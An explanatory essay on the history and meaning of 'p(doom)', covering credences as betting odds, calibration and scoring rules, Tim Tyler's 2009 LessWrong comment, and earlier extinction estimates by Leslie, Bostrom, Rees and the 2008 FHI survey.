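# Where p(doom) came from: personal probabilities of AI catastrophe in the early rationalist community

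## What is p(doom), and what does a personal probability mean?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability of existential catastrophe, now usually one caused by artificial intelligence. The "p" is standard notation for probability, and "doom" is the event. Someone who says "my p(doom) is 20%" is reporting a belief rather than a measurement. Public figures' estimates range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist) to 99.9% and higher (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

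The term came out of the rationalist community, which formed around a few blogs in the late 2000s. Its members tried to reason better by studying human bias and treating beliefs as probabilities. The usual candidate for the term's first appearance is a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left on one of those blogs in May 2009. But people may have put percentages on human extinction long before anyone wrote "p(doom)", and the 2009 comment may have had little to do with the question journalists were asking by 2023. The term and the practice may therefore have different origins.

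Only a few people and institutions matter for the early history. Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog on human rationality. Its two main writers were Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had long promoted betting markets as a way to forecast. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The blog's sponsor was the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study very large risks.

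In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new community site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Scott Alexander, who then posted as Yvain, was one of LessWrong's most popular writers. In 2013 he started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, and much of the community's attention shifted there.

### What counts as doom

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, but also a future in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, under AI systems that will never return control. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, loosely follows Ord and counts any event that drastically lowers the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. He admits that the definition's boundaries are unclear. For example, if "potential" means the expected value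 of the future, then merely learning that the universe is smaller than we thought would be an existential catastrophe, though nobody intends the term to cover that.

Because "doom" covers more than death, one person can hold several different probabilities for it. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within those ten years.

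The three figures overlap. Takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 percentage points, mass death from other causes (such as a more destructive war) accounts for 9, and the remaining 15 cover outcomes such as permanent dystopia or a civilisation that drives itself mad. Takeover also accounts for 11 of the 20 points for mass death, so he expected most people to still be alive at the ten-year mark in about half of takeovers.

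Christiano's numbers also depended on his assumptions. The 22% consists of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for takeover by the smarter systems that those systems build. When a commenter asked what he was assuming, Christiano said the 15% would rise to about 50% if nobody tried to avoid a takeover.

He published the breakdown because people had misread figures he quoted on a podcast. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* reported that he put the risk of a takeover that kills many or most people at 10 to 20%, but the headline gave only the top of the range. A headline in the Independent gave 50%, which is close to his figure for a different outcome, a ruined future of any kind.

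Dates and conditions matter as much as the choice of outcome. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another occurs, and one finds it by dividing the probability of both by the probability of the condition:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Carlsmith built his estimate entirely from such pieces. He broke the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He chose that date because many of his readers could expect to live to see it. The systems he had in mind can outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, can make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. In each row, the last column below multiplies the probabilities of the steps that remain if a reader accepts everything down to that row.

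| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability, given the steps above | Chance of catastrophe by this path, if one grants the steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 8% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 10% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 25% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 38% |
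| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |

The product of the middle column is about 5%, Carlsmith's headline figure. Dividing it by 65% gives the risk if such systems become feasible, which is about 8%. For someone already convinced that safety is the harder engineering problem, his estimates imply a risk of 25%. Carlsmith said that a later date, or the condition that sufficiently advanced systems exist, would raise his estimate. He also said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the six steps, and by May 2022 he had raised the total to above 10%.

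In conversation people rarely say which of these they mean. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post that urged people concerned about AI risk to drop the term, King (2024) listed four possible meanings and alluded to about ten more. The four were: death by AI within 5 to 10 years, death by AI within 80 to 200 years, death shortly after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and death shortly after superintelligence. Suppose two people both think it 90% likely that humanity loses control of its future and 5% likely that AI kills everyone. If one reports the first number as her p(doom) and the other reports the second, they will argue even though their estimates are the same.

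A person's p(doom) also depends on whose reasoning goes into it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2024 that his own impression was of a risk above 50%, but that his estimate was 10 to 20% after taking other people's views into account.

### Belief as a betting price

None of these figures can be a frequency. A weather service can count how often rain followed a certain kind of sky, but there are no past centuries with advanced AI to count. The same difficulty arises outside catastrophes. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* gives the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's example of the surgeon who gave the first heart transplant patient a 70% chance of survival, with no earlier operations to draw on. If probabilities are frequencies, the surgeon's statement made no sense.

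p(doom) makes sense as a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, worked out this reading in a 1926 paper published in 1931, after his death. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti reached the same idea independently, but he rejected Ramsey's view that coins and dice might also have objective probabilities.

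Both men tied belief to betting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, de Finetti defined your credence in an event as the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The price has to be one you would accept on either side, because a buyer would like to pay one cent for a one-dollar ticket and a seller would like to get 99 cents for it. You are indifferent between buying and selling only at the price you consider fair.

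A credence can also be stated as fair odds, the form bookmakers use. For a credence p, the fair odds against the event are (1 − p)/p to 1. A credence of 20% gives 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1 against, which means you risk $1 to win $4. You expect to win $4 in one case out of five and lose $1 in each of the other four, so you expect to break even. To convert back, odds of 4 to 1 against are a probability of 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. Carlsmith's original 5% is 19 to 1 against, and a p(doom) of 95% is 19 to 1 in favor.

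The betting picture also shows why credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone gives 20% to extinction, 10% to a takeover that people survive, and only 25% to "one or the other". An opponent sells her $1 bets on the first two outcomes for 20 and 10 cents, and buys a $1 bet on "one or the other" from her for 25 cents. She has paid 30 cents and received 25, and she owes the opponent any dollar she wins, so she loses 5 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Christiano's figures pass this test, since 22, 9 and 15 add up to 46.

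Actual bets are an unreliable measure of how probable a person thinks an event is. People may refuse to bet, or bet dishonestly to mislead others, and a dollar means more to a poor person than to a billionaire. The event can also make the winnings worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man who, at the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. The standard solution is to define a person's credence, or personal probability, by the odds she regards as fair, whether or not she would bet at those odds. This avoids the problems with actual bets, but the definition no longer rests on behavior that other people can check.

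A person may have no single fair price for a bet on AI catastrophe. Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Using his low-end and high-end guesses for each step of his argument gave a range of about 1% to about 40%. Christiano said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and he told readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. It seems best to treat most p(doom)s as similarly rough. Two people who answer 5% and 50% see the world differently, but the difference between 15% and 20% may not reflect any disagreement.

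### Calibration and scoring

Avoiding a Dutch book is a weak requirement, because a person can satisfy every rule of probability and still be 99.9% sure that one particular sentence rules the universe. Credences also have to be connected to what happens. Ramsey suggested that if someone tends to conclude that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, his best credence in that conclusion is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

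Forecasters call this match "calibration". When a well-calibrated person gives claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them come true. Here is an invented record of 70 forecasts.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

This forecaster is well calibrated up to 70% but overconfident at 90%, where she should have said 70%. The table can show this only because it pools many forecasts, since a single failed claim at 90% is little evidence of overconfidence.

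It is also easy to be well calibrated without being useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A scoring rule grades each forecast separately, so a forecaster scores better when she can tell the wet days from the dry ones.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a bill a 20% chance of passing this year scores 0.2² = 0.04 if it fails and (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if it passes.

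The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. With natural logarithms, the same forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the bill fails and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it passes.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster expects her best score when she states her real credence. Suppose she believes 20%. If she says so, her expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she says 5% to sound sensible, she expects about 0.18, and if she says 50% to get attention, she expects 0.25. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected score is also worse at 5% (−0.64) than at 20% (−0.50).

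Some reasonable-looking rules don't work this way. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, her expected penalty for stating a probability q would be 0.2 + 0.6q, and she would minimize it by saying 0%.

The two proper scoring rules, Brier and logarithmic, treat extreme probabilities differently. Yampolskiy's stated range runs from 99.9% to 99.999999%. If no catastrophe happens, the Brier scores for the two ends are almost the same, at 0.998 and very nearly 1, but the logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −18.4. A forecaster who says exactly 0% or exactly 100% and is wrong gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

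## Who first wrote "p(doom)", and what did he mean by it?

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a LessWrong comment that Tim Tyler posted on 25 May 2009. He wanted to know why other people's estimates of the chance of doom had been so consistently too high, and he didn't give an estimate of his own.

### The "This Failing Earth" thread

Tyler was commenting on Yudkowsky's essay "This Failing Earth". Yudkowsky wrote that we would probably call a state failed if gangs ruled some of its cities, and asked what we should then conclude about a planet that contains North Korea. He accepted the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which history keeps branching and many versions of Earth exist. He wondered whether those Earths fall into a successful cluster and a failing one, with ours in the second. He speculated that the successful Earths might let strong states conquer hopeless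 neighbours, or that their ancient Greeks might have discovered natural selection and bred people for intelligence.

For Yudkowsky, though, what counts is whether a planet builds "Friendly AI", his term for a powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity. He suspected that the successful Earths were little better prepared to build one, and might even do worse if they handed the problem to prestigious bureaucrats. So he wrote that this Earth "isn't all that much more doomed" for having botched its financial system and its international relations. He called it failing rather than failed because nobody had yet messed up the first AI. He gave no probability of catastrophe in the essay.

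Tyler found the essay gloomy. He thought humanity's position was "pretty sweet", and better than we should expect on anthropic grounds. Anthropic reasoning starts from the fact that observers can only find themselves in places where observers could arise. Tyler said this guarantees us a planet where intelligence can evolve, but not one from which it can easily spread through the universe. Another commenter wasn't convinced, and replied that if a technological path to space exists, it's no miracle that intelligent creatures find it. Tyler admitted that he had only an impression and no hard scientific case.

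He then asked how his view could be squared with all the people predicting disaster. The people who warn of great risks, he said, often have plans to raise the alarm or save the world. He guessed that the wish to be a hero came first and the prophecy followed from it. He also called the end of the world probably the most repeated incorrect prediction of all time. One of his examples was the Doomsday Clock, with which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists shows how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. Tyler said that the clock had stood at about five minutes to midnight for over 50 years, and that this might have something to do with selling the Bulletin. (He had the history wrong: the clock stood at two minutes in 1953 and at 17 in 1991.)

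Tyler got two objections. The first was that living in a world that hasn't ended is not evidence, because nobody could live in one that has. The second was that there are now plausible ways for the world to end, which earlier prophets didn't have. Tyler introduced the term in his answer to the second. He wrote that he had been wondering why p(doom) "has apparently been so consistently overestimated", and he now suggested attention-seeking as another reason. His examples were the astronomer Martin Rees, who got noticed by putting a probability of 0.5 in a book, and politicians such as Al Gore. He concluded that frightening people may simply be good marketing.

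### Was p(doom) overestimated?

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a short 2005 paper in *Nature*, gives a serious argument for the first objection. It dealt with disasters such as a collapse of the vacuum or a microscopic black hole that swallows the planet. It mainly argued that Earth's long survival doesn't show such events to be rare, because observers exist only in places that have escaped them. Suppose that either every planet has a 90% chance of being destroyed before the present day, or every planet has a 1% chance. In both cases, everyone still alive sees a past without a doomsday, so they can't use that record to work out which chance is the real one.

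Tyler replied that he was pointing to how long the world had lasted, not merely to its existence. This reply has some merit. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* derived a limit that avoids the selection problem: at most one planet-ending catastrophe per billion years, with 99.9% confidence. In a later exchange, Tyler suggested getting around the problem by looking at smaller disasters, which leave survivors to count them, and at how other species have fared. He also argued that if someone claims we escaped a thousand asteroids by luck, a better explanation is that the asteroids were never there.

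These repairs work best for natural hazards that have been present all along. The billion-year limit applies to catastrophes that come from outside, and we can't learn anything about a technology that nobody has built yet from a long record without asteroid strikes. That was the point of the second objection, and Tyler didn't answer it. He assumed the overestimation was real and explained it.

Tyler also hadn't shown that anyone had overestimated the risk. His evidence was a list of failed prophecies, most of which came without probabilities. A prophecy that the world will certainly end on a given day is refuted once that day passes, but Rees's 50% covered the period to 2100, so it could hardly have failed by 2009. To show that people who state such probabilities tend to set them too high, Tyler would have needed a collection of dated forecasts to compare with what happened, as in a calibration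 table.

### What Tyler meant by "doom"

Tyler's "doom" could have any cause. The Doomsday Clock began as a warning about nuclear weapons, Gore was known for his warnings about the climate, and Rees's book covered a range of dangers. AI was part of the context because Yudkowsky had written about it, but Tyler's comment doesn't limit the term to AI. He set no date or condition, and didn't say whether doom meant extinction or something milder.

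Tyler also used "p" differently from most people who now ask about p(doom). Saying that p(doom) has been overestimated treats it as a quantity with a correct value, and in later comments he wrote of "the actual value of p(DOOM)". In today's sense, a p(doom) is a personal degree of belief, and two people's can differ without either having made an error. Tyler probably wasn't taking a position in the philosophy of probability, since people who think of probabilities as personal also speak loosely of overestimates. Still, "what's your p(doom)?" would have been an odd question to ask about the quantity he described.

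Tyler's optimism depended on what he counted as doom. In another discussion he said he expected cultural and technological evolution to overtake biological evolution, and he linked to his own account of an engineered future in which humans as we know them apparently "play a pretty insignificant role". He didn't present this as a catastrophe, but it could well be one under Ord's definition if people lost control of their future in the process. Someone who shared Tyler's expectations but used Ord's definition might therefore report a high p(doom).

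### His case against the Singularity Institute

Over the following years Tyler kept returning to the subject, usually writing "DOOM" in capitals, and SIAI became his main target. In his fullest argument, he said that people who perceive a large risk found groups to fight it, and that the founders are likely to be those with the highest estimates of p(DOOM). Like other organisations, these groups then try to grow. Their donations rise with the public's estimate of the risk, so they will promote a high one. Tyler concluded that anyone who wanted to know the real value of p(DOOM) should look elsewhere.

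The first half of this argument doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Suppose a thousand people carefully estimate a risk, and their honest answers range from 1% to 60%. The ten who give up their careers to work on it will mostly come from the upper end. A visitor who averages the opinions in their office will get a high number that reflects who works there more than the size of the risk. At least one of Tyler's opponents accepted that self-selection made such organisations a biased source. But self-selection also affects sceptics, since people who think a danger is negligible seldom spend years studying it.

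The second half, about money, met more resistance. One critic replied that SIAI was remarkably bad at raising funds if that was its aim, and that its message was neither frightening nor believable enough to be good marketing. Another commenter, who was involved with SIAI, said that its staff could earn five times as much elsewhere and that talk of doomsday lost them status. He also said that the institute's case didn't depend on a high probability, because so much was at stake that even a small chance of disaster at some point in the next hundred years justified research. If donors reason this way, an organisation gains less from exaggeration than Tyler supposed, since a donor who thinks 2% is enough doesn't need to be told 50%. The organisation would still gain something, because the expected benefit of preventing a disaster grows with its probability.

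Tyler also argued that fear of doom spreads whether or not it is justified. He was commenting on *Our society lacks good self-preservation mechanisms*, a LessWrong post which argued that most past civilisations had collapsed and that ours should expect the same unless it built a system for protecting itself over 50 years or more. Tyler said that people who pass on a warning feel good, and that those they warn are grateful and pass it on too. Believers, he said, then explain why this time is different from earlier failed predictions. His opponent called this name-calling, because the same things could be said whether or not the danger was real.

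Both of them were partly right. In an example with invented numbers, someone starts with a 10% credence in some danger. If people would raise the alarm 95% of the time when the danger is real and 90% of the time when it isn't, hearing the alarm should raise that credence only to 10.5%. If they would raise a false alarm just 10% of the time, the alarm should raise it to 51%. So if Tyler was right about how predictions of doom spread, the fact that people are warning us is weak evidence. But discounting the warnings only returns the estimate to about 10%, and gives no reason to go lower. Whether the starting figure should be 10% depends on the arguments about the danger itself, which Tyler's account of the messengers didn't address.

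Other members found Tyler tiresome. Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter, said that Tyler kept finding shallow analogies between doomsday cults and people concerned with existential risk, and announcing them as though nobody had noticed. Nick Tarleton complained that everyone already knew of the resemblance and that repeating it was boring. Another member admitted to regarding Tyler as a "troll" for much too long, because he repeated the same criticisms without acknowledging the replies. An incisive comment of Tyler's on an unrelated subject led this member to consider him a "contrarian" instead. Some people defended him, and one objected when Nesov mocked a position that Tyler hadn't taken.

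Tyler, the first person known to have written "p(doom)", was an opponent of the people now associated with the term. He told members that he got some value from SIAI but thought its overall effect was negative, that he wasn't on their side, and that he planned to join another group.

### Did Tyler coin the term?

The term is usually attributed to Tyler with the qualifier "presumably", based on his comment and Kevin Roose's December 2023 New York Times article. The comment is good evidence that Tyler used the term in May 2009, but much weaker evidence that he was the first to use it, and an article written 14 years later can't add much on that point.

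Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* traces the term instead to an inside joke in rationalist circles at the end of the 2000s. Tyler's comment fits that place and period, but it doesn't fit the description of an inside joke, because he was complaining about the insiders and, though sarcastic about doom, used the notation as though it were ordinary. If there was a joke, it may have started before his comment, in which case he borrowed the term, or it may have started afterwards.

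The parts of the expression were older. By the 1990s philosophers were debating the Doomsday Argument, which uses Bayesian reasoning to argue that humanity is more likely to die out early than we would otherwise think. The London Review of Books' *Apocalypse not just now* explains that one of the argument's two competing hypotheses was called "Doom Soon". Writing the argument in symbols would require something like P(Doom Soon), which has one more word than Tyler's expression.

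A closer precursor comes from the blog Overcoming Bias in the summer of 2008, when some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. Yudkowsky had written that a lottery with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the collider did. But he admitted that he couldn't make a million statements as secure as "the collider is safe" and be wrong only once. A commenter argued that this was inconsistent, because by Yudkowsky's own estimates the collider was the greater danger, and compared the two risks as P(Doomsday Lottery Device Win) and P(Doomsday LHC). The comment must date from that summer, because another reader quoted it while referring to the blog's open thread for June.

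P(Doomsday LHC) counts as a precursor of Tyler's notation, since it also denotes the probability that the world ends and appeared in the same community most of a year earlier. But it refers to only one machine, and the commenter used it only to compare that machine with an imaginary lottery. Tyler's version covers all causes at once, so people can talk about p(doom) as a single number. There is no sign that he took it from the earlier comment.

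LessWrong's readers were used to writing probabilities as P(...), with any event in the brackets. In the arguments about SIAI, one of Tyler's opponents wrote "P(risk)" where Tyler had written "p(DOOM)". Someone else in the same exchange wrote "p(success)", and added that comparing values was pointless until everyone meant the same thing by success. King made much the same complaint about p(doom) in 2024. Because the notation was so easy to adapt, several people could have arrived at "p(doom)" separately, and someone who used it in 2022 may never have heard of Tyler.

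In those exchanges only Tyler writes "p(DOOM)", and his opponents use other terms, which also suggests that the term didn't catch on at once. Few uses are known from before 2022, and most of the early ones are his. Nobody seems to have published a count for 2009 to 2021, and a reliable one would be hard to make. Many search engines ignore brackets and capital letters, so a search for "p(doom)" also finds pages where a stray "p" stands next to "doom". A count of the term would also miss people who wrote "probability of doom" and meant the same thing. Deleted comments, private mailing lists and chat logs are mostly out of reach, and conversation leaves no record. An example older than Tyler's comment could still turn up in an archive, but even a complete archive wouldn't show whether the people who made the term popular in 2023 learned it from him, learned it from each other, or came up with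 it independently.

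## Who put probabilities on human extinction before LessWrong existed?

Philosophers and scientists published probabilities for the end of humanity more than a decade before Tyler wrote "p(doom)". The best-known figures came from the philosopher John Leslie in 1996, Nick Bostrom in 2002 and Martin Rees in 2003. In 2008 Bostrom's institute also collected guesses from people at a conference, including some about superintelligent AI.

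### Leslie, Bostrom and Rees

In his book *The End of the World*, Leslie called humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". People usually quote him as giving a 30% risk of extinction, which is the lowest risk his sentence allows. A month before the book came out, Leslie (1996) had put the risk at 40% in *The end is nigh*.

Leslie had started at about 5%, which he called a "guesstimate", after going through a long list of dangers that included nuclear and biological war, the loss of the ozone layer, runaway warming, particle physics accidents and computers. He wrote that people working on AI often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century, and that several of them thought it might be good if computers replaced us altogether.

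Leslie went from 5% to 40% because of the Doomsday Argument, according to which we should be reluctant to believe that we were born exceptionally early among all the humans who will ever live, as we must have been if humanity lasts for millions of years. It's hard to see why he stopped at 40%, and he didn't explain it in the article. Going from 5% to 40% means going from odds of 1 to 19 to odds of 2 to 3, which requires evidence about 13 times as probable if extinction is near as if it isn't. But in Leslie's own illustration, about one in ten of all humans will have lived alongside us if extinction is near, and perhaps one in 10,000 if humanity goes on for much longer. That is a ratio of 1,000, which would raise 5% to 98%.

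In *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a 1996 review of Leslie's book for Times Higher Education, the engineer Ronald Bracewell complained that after so much technical discussion Leslie merely told readers what he felt inclined to say. Leslie had decided against combining the separate risks mathematically because the total can't exceed 100%. Bracewell pointed out that actuaries have a standard method for this. In the simplest case, one multiplies the chances of surviving each danger, so the total risk never exceeds 100% however many dangers one adds. For example, ten independent dangers of 3% each leave a survival chance of 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, and a total risk of 26%.

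Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave his "subjective opinion" that it would be "misguided" to set the probability of an existential disaster lower than 25%, and added that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He set no date for the disaster, which he defined as one that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

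Bostrom described a direct and an indirect way to reach such a number. The direct way is to list everything that could go wrong, give each item a probability and add them up. The indirect way is to look for general constraints, such as the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, which might mean that few civilisations survive for long after reaching our stage. He did some of both. His top four ways humanity might suddenly die out were, in order, deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, and a badly programmed superintelligence. But he put no percentages on them, and said he had no room to explain the indirect arguments in detail. So readers can see what he considered, but not why his minimum was 25% rather than 10% or 40%.

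Unlike Leslie, Bostrom thought it would be a mistake to apply the Doomsday Argument to our actual situation. He also thought the exact figure mattered little, since even a risk of about 1% would deserve very serious attention.

Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote in *Our Final Century* that the odds were "no better than 50-50" that "our present civilisation on earth" would survive to the end of the century. The diplomat Crispin Tickell quoted the sentence in a review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (2003), and said he had more faith in human ingenuity.

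Rees was writing about civilisation, but his figure was soon applied to the species. The British edition had the subtitle "The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", and a summary of the American edition, *Our final hour* (2003), gave humanity a 50-50 chance of surviving the next century. Rees himself was more careful. Campbell (2003), reviewing *Our Final Century*, reported hearing him agree on the radio that the title should perhaps have had a question mark. In Vision's interview *Our Fragile Future*, Rees said that he wasn't predicting the end of the world, and that he wasn't an expert in many of the relevant sciences but had tried to quote people who were.

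None of the three showed how he got from the evidence to his number. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) examined 67 numerical claims about existential risks in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, a review first published in 2020. They put Rees among those who offered an opinion "without reference to clear reasoning". They judged Bostrom's figure similar, although he seemed to have started from the indirect arguments and adjusted for other evidence. They rated individual opinions low to medium for rigour and very low for handling uncertainty.

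Beard and colleagues rated the Doomsday Argument and its relatives even lower for rigour. People have used such arguments to support both a chance below 2.5% of human extinction within 5,100 years and a 20% chance within a century. Beard and colleagues still found the arguments somewhat useful as a starting point to be adjusted as evidence comes in, and said Leslie had used them this way. Their ratings are informal judgements too, and they made the common mistake of describing Rees's figure as a probability of human extinction.

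### Why the three figures can't be compared

| | Event | By when | Stated risk | Risk per century, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | Human extinction | About 2500 | At least 30% | 7% |
| Bostrom | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | No date | At least 25% | Can't be calculated |
| Rees | End of our present civilisation | 2100 | At least 50% | 51% |

The last column comes from Aird (2020), who compiled a database of such estimates. Leslie's 70% chance of surviving five centuries works out to a 93% chance of surviving each one (0.7 to the power of 1/5). This assumes that every century is equally dangerous, which Leslie didn't believe. For example, he thought a disaster from self-copying nanomachines was probably two or three centuries away.

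Even with the same time span, the figures would cover different events. Extinction would be both an end to our civilisation, the event Rees estimated, and an existential disaster, the event Bostrom estimated. A collapse after which people rebuilt civilisation would count only towards Rees's figure. If a world government permanently stopped progress, that would count towards Bostrom's figure, though much of our present civilisation might survive. Someone could therefore accept all three figures without contradiction, as long as they expected most collapses of civilisation to leave survivors.

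All three men also gave a minimum for the risk. An estimate of "at least 25%" is consistent with an estimate of 90%, and it can't be graded with a scoring rule, which requires a single number.

Aird averaged eight estimates, including Leslie's and Rees's, and got about 18% per century. It isn't clear which outcome this average refers to, since some of the estimates were for extinction and others for existential catastrophe or the end of civilisation. Aird acknowledged the database's limits and noted that he hadn't properly read the original works by Leslie, Bostrom or Rees.

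### The 2008 survey

The Future of Humanity Institute's survey avoided some of these problems because everyone answered the same questions about the same period. Participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford (17–20 July 2008) gave their best guesses at the chance of different kinds of disaster before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom reported the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008).

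| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
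| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | not asked | not asked | 19% |

AI stands out more for the pattern of the answers than for the size of its risk. Its median estimate is 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction, while for every other cause the median is much lower for extinction. This suggests that respondents thought a superintelligence that killed a billion people would probably go on to kill everyone.

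Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, although some might have meant zero. They also mentioned several likely biases. One was unpacking bias, the tendency to find an event more probable when someone spells out the ways it could happen, as the survey did. Another was the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They didn't say how many people had answered.

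Beard and colleagues rated surveys of this kind slightly higher than individual opinions for rigour, but still low for how they handle uncertainty. Pooling guesses helps most when people make them independently, but people at the same conference can easily influence each other.

Multiplying two median estimates can also give a different result from taking the median of each person's combined estimate. Suppose three people give superintelligence a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of arriving, and give extinction a 1%, 50% and 90% chance if it does. The median answer to each question is 50%, so their product is 25%. But the three people's own probabilities of extinction from superintelligence are 0.9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

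The survey's total of 19% was not unusual among people who studied the subject. In a later paper, *Existential Risk*, Bostrom called estimates of 10–20% for this century fairly typical and said they relied heavily on subjective judgment.

### When the calculated risk is tiny

Physicists had calculated the risk from particle colliders rather than guessing it, and found it very small. One analysis examined the fear that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an American machine, would create "strange matter" that converts the whole Earth into more of itself. The analysis put the probability below two in a billion per year of operation.

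Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that such a figure is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. All three worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and their test case was the Large Hadron Collider. If X is the catastrophe and A is "the safety argument is sound", then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and we give the catastrophe a one-in-a-thousand chance if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The table below keeps these two assumptions and changes only the calculated risk.

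| Calculated risk, if the argument is sound | Risk after allowing for error | Share that comes from the second term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.99% | 0.001% |

The second term stays at one in a million no matter how small the calculated risk gets, so it makes up most of the total when the calculated risk is below that level.

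Ord and colleagues had some evidence that a one-in-a-thousand chance of error isn't too pessimistic. They cited an estimate that journals would retract between one and ten papers in every thousand if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The RHIC analysis needed about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each would add up to a 0.3% chance of error overall. The safety case did have a gap, because it didn't account for the selection problem. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* corrected for this only after RHIC had been running for five years. The corrected risk was still below one in a trillion per year, but that calculation could also contain mistakes.

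An entire theory can also be wrong. In an earlier post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, Ord imagined late nineteenth-century physicists calculating the chance that an experiment could curve space and time. They would have answered zero, because they believed Newton's mechanics was the final theory.

The weakest part of the argument is the probability of disaster if the safety case is flawed. Ord and colleagues admitted that we have very little idea what it should be, but they calculated how low it would need to be for someone willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people at risk and a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, it would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody could claim that without further argument. A defender of the collider could reply that most mistakes in a safety report don't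 make the end of the world any more likely. Some people worried that the argument would also forbid dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answered that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world.

Even a calculated risk of doomsday is partly a personal probability, because people have to use their own judgment to estimate how likely a respectable argument is to be wrong and how likely doomsday would be if it were.

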